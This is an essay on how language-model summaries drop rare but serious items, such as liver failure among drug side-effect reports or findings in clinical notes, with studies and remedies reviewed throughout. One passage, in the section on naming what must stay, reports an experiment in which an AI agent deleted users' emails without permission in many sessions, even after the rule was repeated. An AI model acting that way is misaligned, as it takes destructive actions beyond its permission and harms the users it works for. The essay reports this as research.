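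In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an essay for Singapore's civil service, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman argue that omissions do more damage than irrelevant content, which readers can ignore. They imagine a case worker who uses a summary to check someone's history. If the summary leaves out that the person supports a relative with a severe chronic illness, the worker may overestimate how much time and money the person has. Automatic minutes might record a meeting's decisions but drop the objections, so people who read only the minutes won't learn of them.

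The essay also explains why testing a summariser in advance offers limited protection. Poor results are a good reason not to use it, but a summariser that tests well can still leave out something essential, because what counts as essential depends on the reader's task and can change along the way. For example, an official might start by looking for common patterns in traffic accidents, then want to know whether late-night accidents differ from rush-hour ones. A summary that was adequate for the first question could lack the information needed to answer the second. The essay's examples are hypothetical, and it has no data on how often such omissions lead to bad decisions.

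An omission changes a decision only if several things happen together:

P(wrong decision) = P(omitted) × P(nobody reads the source) × P(item would have changed the decision) × P(nothing else supplies it in time)

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose, using invented figures, that they are 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.04, so one omission in ten leads to a wrong decision. Suppose also that the officer's colleagues, who might have mentioned the liver failures, start to rely on summaries from the same model. If that raises the last probability to 0.75, the product triples to 0.12, even though the model omits no more than before.

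### Drug reports at the FDA

For a 2024 poster, researchers from the FDA and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had four small language models summarise real side-effect reports from the agency's database, one at a time. They fine-tuned one model on about a million such reports and on medical articles, and gave the others a single example in the prompt. They compared the results with 26 summaries written by human reviewers, all about allergic reactions.

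One report described a 60-year-old man whose throat closed 30 minutes after an injection of tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. Gemma 2B's summary scored 0.94 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the human-written summary (1 is a perfect match). But Gemma's summary stated that the man was admitted to hospital, when the report said only that he went to the emergency room. This fabrication made the reaction look more severe than it did in the report.

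The same Gemma summary also omits that the man stopped taking tirzepatide, which the human reviewer recorded. A safety reviewer needs to know whether a patient stopped the drug and what happened next, because that helps to show whether the drug caused the problem. Lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission, since the report had only 160 words and each summary had nearly 70.

All four models sometimes skipped or misrepresented important parts of a report. The probabilities the models assigned to their own tokens showed no useful pattern for detecting fabrications, even in a summary that Gemma had invented entirely. These models were tiny by late-2026 standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The test did not cover batches of reports, where a summary can leave out a whole report.

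In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a large language model assistant for its staff. The agency said Elsa could summarise adverse events "to support safety profile assessments". *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that some reviewers called the early version "clunky", and that there were complaints that it made up studies or misrepresented research. The agency later replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

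Version 4.0 came out in May 2026 together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Staff previously had to collect documents for Elsa, but can now ask it a question and have it search the agency's data. This should save a lot of time, but reviewers may come across fewer things they were not looking for, since someone who collects documents by hand at least glances at them.

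The main safeguard is human checking. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes the FDA's statement that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Officials told a conference that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but would not rule out its doing so later.

How well checking protects against omissions depends on how it is done. Comparing each statement in a summary with the reports would not reveal that the summary had left out a case of liver failure. Athni also doubts that the FDA will always have enough people to check. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. Those who remain may gradually lose their skill at judging primary evidence if they seldom read it. Neither the launch statement nor the briefing gives an omission rate for Elsa's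 summaries.

The reports are moving to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched in March 2026 to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. On its AEMS page, the FDA mentions AI only for digitising and redacting reports, not for summarising them. Staff may use Elsa on the same reports, but that would be a separate step.

AEMS could make harm from omissions less likely. It is designed to publish reports as they arrive instead of every quarter, so a doctor or journalist who suspects a liver problem can search for cases without relying on anyone's summary. Regulators can also use statistics to find side effects reported unusually often with one drug, even if a summary leaves them out.

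### Medical advice with something missing

The most detailed evidence on how serious omissions can be comes from medicine, although the largest study tested advice, not summaries. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for help. For each case, three doctors rated how much harm could follow from taking or omitting each action on a long list, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

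Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four medical AI tools that search reference sources before answering. The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Reiter cites a lower figure, 76%, from an earlier version of the study. Wu and colleagues consider omissions especially dangerous because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

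The scoring was strict about omissions. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a model implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions, though not necessarily the severe ones, concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would not expect in a reply to a clinical question.

The result also does not apply directly to summaries. A model that gives advice may omit a blood test because it lacks the knowledge to suggest it, whereas a model that summarises already has the important fact in its prompt.

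Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 101 doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included everything useful it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's. So an important item can reach the reader and still not affect the decision, and a better summary would not have helped these doctors.

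### How often clinical notes leave things out

Other researchers have counted omissions in real summaries. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to check notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own consultations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed doctors' comments on summaries of patient records in San Diego. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians review consultation notes sentence by sentence.

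| Source | Texts | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 draft notes | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 summaries with comments | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes | 3.45% of sentences | 1.47% of sentences |

Omissions were more common than fabrications in all three. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found an even higher omission rate, with 47 of 100 summaries leaving out something clinically relevant.

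The rates of 3.45%, 18% and 47% are hard to compare because the studies counted different things, and the lowest rate doesn't necessarily mean the fewest omissions. If the 3.45% applies to the 49,590 sentences in the consultations, it amounts to about 1,700 omissions, or nearly four per note. The study that reported 3.45% used GPT-4 and came from TORTUS, a company that sells an AI scribe. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and verified an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

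Kahl and colleagues' figures are counts of comments by ten doctors, not rates. Their tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so some information never reached the model. Another 27 comments concerned such technical limits. But the tool also left out facts it had received. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered.

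Omissions were more common than fabrications in the Davis notes, but most were minor. The doctors rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5. Seven notes (2%) had an omission rated 4 or 5, and nine (2.5%) had a fabrication rated that high. One serious omission was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another was a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

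Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, but they left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. If unedited notes contained serious omissions as often as the rest, about 0.3% of all drafts, or some 22 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot, would have gone into the record with a serious omission. The true number could be lower, because doctors may have left notes alone when they were good, or higher, because a doctor can edit a note without noticing what is missing.

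The doctors at Davis had been at the consultation and usually checked the note the same day, so they could compare it with what they remembered, but the next doctor to treat the patient will have only the note.

### How readers respond

Summaries can change what people choose. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

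This is not the usual effect of a summary, because the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had drastically changed a review's tone, for example from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), shows how the tone changed when four models each summarised 1,000 product reviews. The table adds up the paper's figures for changes in each direction.

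| Model | Summary more positive | Summary more negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Three of the models made reviews sound better about as often as they made them sound worse, while Phi-3 mostly made them sound worse. All four most often turned a positive review into a neutral one. A shopper who read many such summaries would not necessarily buy more.

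Omission is one way a summary can change the tone of its source. If a review begins with praise and ends with a serious fault, a summary that focuses on the beginning will sound too positive. In the published version, about 10% of summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning of the source than to its middle. But the buying experiment did not separate the effect of omitting something from the effect of rewording it.

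Summarising by common themes can also favour people who try to manipulate the summary. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because fake reviews resemble one another and so create themes of their own. Duplicate reports could accidentally have a similar effect on summaries of side effects. The FDA warns that its data contain many duplicates, and several copies of one report about nausea could make nausea look more common and leave even less room for rare events.

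Other experiments have found much smaller effects on readers. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes one in which people read about history and then gave their opinions, which were scored higher the more liberal they were. The average score was 3.47 after a Wikipedia text and 3.57 after an ordinary chatbot summary. The effect may be smaller because people hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about headphones they have never used.

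Summaries can also help people who have too much to read. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 soldiers and analysed the results of 29. Each soldier had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles, about a third of which were directly useful. Fourteen had AI search, automatic summaries and a tool that highlighted names and places. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

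The AI group scored 18.2 on average and the other group 11.5. The standard was a set of answers from seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. The AI group also came closer to the experts' estimates of how likely various claims were to be true, and it did not become more confident in its sources. Its advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that required longer arguments about conflicting or ambiguous information.

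This is good evidence that such tools help under time pressure, though the experiment was small and an author worked at the AI company Aleph Alpha. It does not show how much the summaries contributed, because the AI group also had better search. More importantly, the participants had a list of questions, so they knew what to look for, whereas in the safety officer's case nobody has thought to ask about liver failure. A closer test would put an unexpected danger in a few of the articles and count how many people in each group mentioned it.

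CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns military commanders that language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, especially under stress. The soldiers in the experiment reported no extra confidence, but they were answering questions about an attack seven or eight years earlier, and nothing depended on their answers.

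### The hurried reader and the unread pile

Comparing a model's summary with the work of a careful person who reads everything is unfair if no such person is available. Reading 6 million reports a year for five minutes each would take 500,000 hours, the full-time work of about 280 people. Hospitals have a similar problem. Kahl and colleagues cite research showing that clinical notes had grown 60% longer over a decade and that doctors spend more than five minutes reviewing each patient's chart.

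Several studies have compared models' summaries with doctors' summaries, and most found the models' somewhat less complete or more prone to error. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which the model had written. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the model and 5 for the doctors, while correctness was similar. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

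*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covered 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The models' summaries averaged 2.9 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.8. Reviewers rated the potential for harm as low for both, at 0.84 for the models and 0.36 for the doctors on a scale from 0 to 7. In an older test, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the models' notes scored slightly lower than the doctors' for completeness (4.00 against 4.16 out of 5), but the gap was larger for patient safety (4.06 against 4.50).

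Models sometimes do better than clinicians. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, the model's summary had the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases. One reason was that the model left out nothing important, while one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission. Human records in intensive care are also far from complete, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. Overall, models are much closer to busy doctors than to a perfect record. Doing nothing can be worse than relying on either. In Wu and colleagues' test, an imaginary adviser who always recommended no action made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

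For the 1,000 drug reports, even a mediocre summary could be better than a hurried reader. Reading 100 of them at random gives the officer a 27% chance of finding a liver failure, while a staged summary that keeps half of such reports at each of two stages has a 58% chance of mentioning one. If the officer does both, and the two chances are independent, the chance of learning about liver failure is

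1 − (0.42 × 0.73) ≈ 0.69

The summary helps here because the officer reads it in addition to the reports. If the officer read only the summary, the result would depend on the model's instructions. A summary limited to the main themes might almost never mention liver failure, leaving the officer worse off than if they had read 100 reports and no summary.

These figures also leave out an advantage of the hurried reader, who knows after reading 100 reports that 900 remain and can tell a manager so. With a summary of all 1,000, the same reader may think the job is finished. Summaries could therefore make an office that has never had time to read its reports more confident without making it much better informed.

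### Documented harm and plausible harm

Researchers have documented many omissions, some of which could have been dangerous, but it is harder to document an injury that resulted from one. The doctors at Davis rated only potential harm and did not follow up the patients. In Kahl and colleagues' study, doctors used a test version of the tool. Wu and colleagues compared advice with experts' ratings, and no patient received the treatment. The Canadian audit could not establish whether models or officials had left views out.

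Incomplete summaries could do enough harm in drug safety to take seriously, even without a confirmed case. Trial results for the drug dilevalol suggested that about one patient in 5,000 would die or need a liver transplant. If 10,000 people a month started taking a drug with that risk, and an incomplete summary delayed its safety review by three months, 30,000 more people would take it and about six of them would die or need a transplant. The rate comes from the FDA's rule of thumb, but the number of patients and the delay are invented.

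Investigators would find it hard to connect those six cases with the summary. They would need the original reports, the summary, a record of what the safety officer had read, and good reason to think the liver failures would have changed the decision. If they looked only at the officer's file, they would find an accurate summary and a sensible decision based on it.

Some evidence comes from live care. The medical reference service epocrates reports on a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital, where 11 doctors received AI drafts of their patients' hospital summaries by email and could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers concluded that such systems could be used "with minimal safety risk". That is encouraging, but these doctors were treating the patients, so they had a good chance of spotting a gap. The safety results also came from the doctors' own reports, which could include only the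 omissions they noticed.

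## Ways to keep rare but serious cases in a summary

A remedy for one cause of omission may do nothing for another. Better training will not help if the model never received the report, and a larger input limit will not help if the user asked only for main themes. Researchers have proposed many fixes, and Alessa and colleagues alone tested 18. The table lists the main kinds of fix and the causes they address.

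| Cause of the omission | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The request excluded rare items | Name what the summary must keep | Someone has to write the list |
| The model learned to favour some content | Train it further | Needs training data and access to the model |
| The item was in a bad position, or an earlier summary dropped it | Extract facts from each report separately | One model call per report |
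| The item is rare in the batch | Compare its share with its usual share | Needs data on other medicines |
| The model did not recognise the danger | Have people read suspicious reports | Staff time, much of it spent on false alarms |

### Naming what must stay

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. Instead of asking for main themes, the safety officer could ask for "every case of any condition on this list, even if only one patient had it", and attach the EMA's list of designated medical events. The request then covers liver failure. The instruction has to be specific, because asking models in general terms to be accurate made several of them overgeneralise more.

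Even a specific instruction can fail when the input is long. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test. It studied how AI systems summarise their own conversations to save space. These summaries have to keep rules the user gave early on, such as not to delete any emails without permission. Such a rule is like one liver failure among 1,000 reports, because both are short, important items surrounded by other text.

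The researchers planted such rules in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Marking a rule as important raised the share that one summariser kept from 9% to 22% in one set of conversations. Telling the summariser to preserve such rules also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in the hardest set, long chats with many user messages.

A separate list worked much better. A small model read each of the user's messages separately and copied any rule into the list. The software then attached the list to the finished summary, so the summariser could not drop any rule on it. This kept 90% of the rules in the hardest set and 94% to 95% in the others, and took at most 13 seconds per conversation.

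Keeping an item in a summary does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In a related experiment, an AI agent deleted no emails without permission before summarising its history, but did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. When the user repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The retention rates may also not carry over to drug reports, because the items were rules for software to follow rather than medical findings.

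### Asking for counts

Another kind of instruction tells the model to count before it writes. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) borrowed this idea from psychology research showing that people often reason better about "3 out of 100" than about "3%". Their prompt asks the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers.

They tested it with five models on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. The results depended on the model. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, one measure of unfairness on the reviews fell from 30.2 to 25.9 for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 25.5 to 30.0 for Llama 3 8B. (The results table's caption labels rises as improvements, but the text and the measure itself imply the opposite.) In one example, the small Llama model wrote the summary without doing the counting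 first.

The summaries were fairest when the researchers put the correct counts in the prompt. That suggests having an ordinary program do the counting wherever possible, because a program will not skip the step or miscount after 600 reports.

REFER aims to correct summaries that misjudge how common something is, but it doesn't make them give more weight to serious cases. The smallest minority in its tests was about a quarter of the input, whereas liver failure appears in only 3 of the 1,000 drug reports. A summary that matched those frequencies would give liver failure 0.3% of its space. The counting step could still help if it covered every side effect, because the model would have to write "liver failure: 3" before deciding what to include.

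### Training for fairer coverage

If a model has learned to neglect certain content, further training might correct it. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* describes a form of preference tuning called FairPO. Instead of relying on raters, it creates its own pairs of summaries in four steps:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, and software finds which group's views the summary covers most and which it covers least.
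2. The software removes a tenth of the documents, all from the best-covered group, and the model summarises the rest. It then does the same with the worst-covered group.
3. The software scores all three summaries on Equal Coverage. The fairest becomes the preferred example and the least fair becomes the rejected one.
4. Training makes summaries like the preferred one more probable. It gives extra weight to examples that correct the model's overall slant.

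FairPO reduced unfairness in all three open models tested. Averaged over reviews and two collections of tweets, Equal Coverage improved by 12% to 21%, and Coverage Parity, which measures a consistent slant across many summaries, improved by 62% to 73%. People also compared 30 pairs of summaries, each with one from a model tuned with FairPO and one from a model tuned with a standard method. They judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in 9.

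Quality stayed about the same, according to an automatic judge. Simply prompting the models to be fair lowered quality more. On factual accuracy, the judge preferred the original summaries to the prompted ones by 51 percentage points for Gemma 2, 24 for Llama 3.1 and 6 for Mistral.

The safety officer could not use FairPO as it stands. It requires access to the model's weights, needs documents already sorted into groups, and ignores groups that make up less than about 10% of a set. It also rewards even coverage of the groups, regardless of how serious their contents are. A developer could adapt the idea by pairing a summary that mentions the liver failures with an otherwise identical one that does not, and training the model to prefer the first. But the model might then learn to mention only the conditions in its training pairs.

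### Settling the content before writing

Another approach takes the choice of content away from the model that writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. A language model first recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. An algorithm then searched for the overall set of opinions that disagreed least with the individual reviews:

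total disagreement = distance from review 1 + distance from review 2 + ...

A language model turned the result into prose only after this. The table compares this approach with one where the model received all the reviews and had to reconcile them as it wrote. GPT-4.1 scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how well it covered the critics' opinions.

| Model | Reconciling while writing | Reconciling first |
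|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 |
| Llama 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 |

The small Llama models improved greatly, but the stronger models gained nothing. GPT-5's score for conveying disagreement between critics fell from 6.66 to 5.13. The method therefore seems most useful to an office that has to run a small model on its own computers.

For rare hazards, the result would depend on how the algorithm treated reports that don't mention the hazard. Suppose three reports mention liver failure and 997 do not. If the algorithm counts the 997 as reports of no liver failure, a summary that includes the condition contradicts 997 reports and one that omits it contradicts three, so the algorithm leaves it out. If it counts them as neutral, including liver failure contradicts no reports, so the condition stays in. Either way, liver failure has to be on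 the list of aspects, because the algorithm can only choose from that list.

Some changes to the summarising process make rare cases less likely to reach the summary. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) describes a method in which software picks a small, balanced sample of opinions for the model to summarise. Samples of 20 cut the amount of text by about 97.5%, and the summaries stayed close in meaning to ones based on every opinion. But in two of the three sampling methods, each topic's quota is its share of the collection times the sample size, rounded to a whole number. Liver failure, at 0.3% of reports, would have a quota of 20 × 0.003 = 0.06, which rounds to zero. The sample would need at least 167 reports for a quota of one.

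### A row for every case

The most promising change is to extract facts from every report before anyone writes a summary. A model reads the reports one at a time and fills in a table row for each.

| Report | Event | On the serious list? | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | Nausea | No | "felt sick after each dose" |
| 212 | Liver failure | Yes | "admitted with hepatic failure" |
| 213 | Headache | No | "dull headache most evenings" |

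This deals with several causes of omission at once. The model reads each report separately, so no report can be lost in the middle of a long input. Every event gets its own row, so common events such as nausea don't take space from rare ones. Because a program counts the rows, the total of three cases can't be lost when the summarising is done in stages. Fabrication is also easy to detect, because software can check that the exact quoted words occur in the report.

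The main drawback of summarising each report separately is that the model has to read the instructions again every time. If the instructions take 300 words and each report has 100, the model reads 400,000 words for 1,000 reports, instead of about 100,000 in a single pass.

In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK tested extraction by giving a commercial model 89 papers, 25 of which had abstracts that reported a side effect. The model found all 25 and processed all 89 papers in 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a person.

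In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and two older models to look for harm from cancer immunotherapy in the records of 442 patients. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues (2026) had a model screen about 500 papers on five drugs, with evidence highlighted for a reviewer to check.

| Test | Material | Share missed |
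|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues | 25 abstracts with a side effect | 0% |
| Nowak and colleagues | About 500 papers | 1.2% |
| Bejan and colleagues | Trial reports, 272 patients | 8% |
| Bejan and colleagues | Selected hospital notes, 70 patients | 14% |
| Bejan and colleagues | All hospital notes, 100 patients | 43% |

The lowest miss rates are the least certain. A model that found all 25 abstracts could still have a true miss rate of up to about 11%. In the test on 500 papers, the reviewer whose decisions served as the correct answers saw the model's suggestions before deciding, so a paper that both overlooked would not count as a miss.

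The 43% partly reflects the threshold the researchers chose. These patients had an average of 264 notes each, and a single mistaken note could produce a false alarm. To balance false alarms against misses, the researchers counted an event only if it appeared in a minimum number of notes, which was 18 for GPT-4o. This rule makes inclusion depend on repetition, which extraction is supposed to avoid.

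Uncertain cases are another weakness. In *From Text to Signal* (2026), Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues asked a model to identify the suspected drugs in 50 papers. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed drugs and wrongly named ones, was 80%. Most failures came from papers describing several patients, where the model missed some pairings of patient and drug. It also left out drugs whose role was only implied. That could be a serious problem with a new hazard, because the cause is often uncertain in the first reports.

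Extraction from official documents seems more reliable. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026), Kefala, Painter and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to list the side effects in European product information, and two researchers checked the current version for every product. The extraction was 95.1% accurate, and missed side effects were the most common error. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a review of 83 drug-safety studies, Kim, Oh and Jeong also found that models did better at narrow extraction than at open-ended reasoning, though few studies had tested them in everyday use.

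### Comparing with other medicines

Once the events are in a table, a program can work out which of them are unusual. Drug regulators have long used *disproportionality statistics*, which compare an event's share of the reports for one medicine with its share for other medicines. A common version is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here, a is the number of reports of the event for this medicine, and b is the number of other reports for this medicine. For all other medicines, the same two counts are c and d.

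Suppose liver failure accounts for 1 in 100,000 reports for other medicines. The table uses invented background shares for all three side effects.

| Side effect | Share for this medicine | Share for other medicines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 0.3% | 0.001% | 300 |
| Nausea | 94% | 10% | 9.4 |
| Headache | 5.7% | 5% | 1.1 |

Liver failure moves from last place to first in the ranking. This calculation is Peyrard's formula with α and β both equal to 1, which divides a unit's share of the source by its share of the background. Peyrard's background is what the reader already knows, while the regulator's is a count of other reports.

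Small numbers make these ratios unstable. With 1,000 reports and a background share of 1 in 100,000, we would expect 0.01 cases by chance. A single case, which could easily be a coding mistake, gives a ratio of 100. If the database tracks 5,000 events this rare, about 50 of them would appear at least once by chance, each with a ratio of at least 100. The chance that any of the 5,000 would appear three times is less than 1 in 1,000.

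For this reason, a common rule requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value (a measure of how far the count departs from chance) of at least 4. Some screening programmes require five cases. The liver failures only just meet the three-case minimum, so missing one would hide the signal. The table shows how often extraction would find them at the three rates from the immunotherapy study, assuming it finds or misses each case independently.

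| Share of cases missed | Finds all three | Finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 78% | more than 99.9% |
| 14% | 64% | 99.7% |
| 43% | 19% | 92% |

A high ratio does not prove that the medicine caused the event. People who take it may already have liver disease, news coverage may have prompted doctors to report cases, or three reports may describe the same patient. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If another 940 patients reported nausea, the share of liver failure would fall from 0.3% to 0.15% and its ratio from 300 to 155, even though the liver cases had not changed. Kefala and colleagues note that current methods produce many false alerts, which regulators must spend time investigating.

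A medicine with a low ratio may still be unsafe. Databases of suspected harm contain many serious events, so the real background share of liver failure could be far above 1 in 100,000. If it were 1 in 500, the ratio would be 1.5 and the three cases would not count as a signal. The formula also doesn't include severity, so three cases of an equally rare but harmless reaction would get the same score as the three liver failures. The EMA's list of designated medical events compensates for this.

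### Putting severity first

These methods can be combined so that the model writing the summary doesn't decide whether to include serious cases. The model extracts events from each report, and a program compares them with the list of serious conditions and calculates the ratios. Any event on the list goes into a separate section at the top, even if there is only one case, and so do events with high ratios. The language model then summarises the remaining reports, and a person reads the original reports for every flagged case.

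For the 1,000 reports, the officer might receive this:

> Liver failure, a serious event, appeared in 3 reports (numbers 212, 508 and 871), and its cause has not been established. The common events were nausea (940 reports) and headache (57). This summary leaves out doses, patients' ages and how long symptoms lasted. The software processed all 1,000 reports.

The report numbers should be links, so that the officer can open the three originals in seconds. Links make it easier to check what the summary contains, but they don't show what is missing. The last line helps with that, and it also shows that the summary cannot answer a question about dose, which might otherwise seem unimportant.

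A program should write as much as possible of the line that lists what the summary leaves out. It can list the events that are in the table but not in the summary, along with any reports it failed to process. If a language model wrote the line from memory, it could leave things out there too.

### What false alarms cost

When serious events are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the software flags all three reports of liver failure and wrongly flags 2% of the other 997 reports, which is about 20. The officer then has 23 reports to read, of which only three (13%) describe liver failure. At five minutes each, they take just under two hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 reports. This is a worthwhile saving, provided the officer reads all 23 with equal care.

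The cost grows quickly as the list gets longer. If the software checks each report for 62 conditions and has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance that a report triggers at least one is

1 − 0.98⁶² ≈ 0.71

The officer would have to read about 710 reports, which would take 59 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per condition would reduce this to about 60 reports and five hours. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, one confusing report might trigger several alarms, which would leave fewer reports to read.

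False-alarm rates as high as 2% are realistic. On the trial reports, the models that Bejan and colleagues tested raised false alarms for about 4% of the possible events that human annotators had not marked. But in most of the 261 false alarms the researchers reviewed, the event was real and the model had wrongly attributed it to the immunotherapy. A system that recorded only events and left a person to judge the cause would avoid many of these errors. In 22 of the 261, the model was right and the annotators had missed the event.

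The workload is much larger for a national database. According to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), the FDA's main database received more than two million reports in 2025. If the software wrongly flagged 6% of them, people would have to read 120,000 false alarms, which would take 10,000 hours, or nearly six full-time jobs. Reading all two million reports would take more than 90 full-time jobs. People would also have to read the genuine serious cases, which make up a much larger share of a real database than of the 1,000-report example.

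An organisation can also decide how much its staff can check and set the detector to match. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, has an adjustable review budget. A larger budget catches more omissions but gives staff more to check. The danger is that a manager sets the budget by the number of staff available rather than by the harm a missed case could do.

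### Hazards that still get through

Giving a model a list of dangers to look for protects only against the dangers on the list. *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes* used a language model to find complications of CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses a patient's modified immune cells. The model did well at detecting two well-known complications and grading their severity, but its performance varied more across the broader range of side effects. A later version of the paper calls the findings on those other side effects preliminary because the researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

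Disproportionality statistics can flag an unlisted hazard because they need only a count and a background share. But the software has to group reports that describe the same hazard in different words. If three patients lose their sense of smell, the descriptions in their reports might be "anosmia", "can't smell anything" and "food has no taste". If the software doesn't group these, it will count three events with one case each, and none will reach the minimum number of cases for a flag.

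Extraction can also miss the same cases that the summariser misses. Bejan and colleagues gave their models a list of terms for each condition, and the models failed to connect "liver inflammation" with hepatitis because the list did not include that phrase. *OmitEHR* learns which facts are important from summaries that clinicians wrote. If those clinicians habitually left out a certain kind of warning sign, it will learn to treat that sign as unimportant.

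A second extractor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two extractors that each miss 14% of cases would together miss about 2% if their errors were independent, but still 14% if they always missed the same cases. Combining a language model with a dictionary search, as Kefala and colleagues suggest, is therefore likely to work better than running two similar models. The dictionary search catches standard terms the model overlooks, and the model can catch unusual wording not in the dictionary.

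Reading a random sample of unflagged reports can reveal hazards that seeded tests miss because nobody thought to plant them. If such a hazard appears in 30 of 1,000 unflagged reports, someone who reads 100 of them at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one case. The chance is much lower if the hazard appears in only three.
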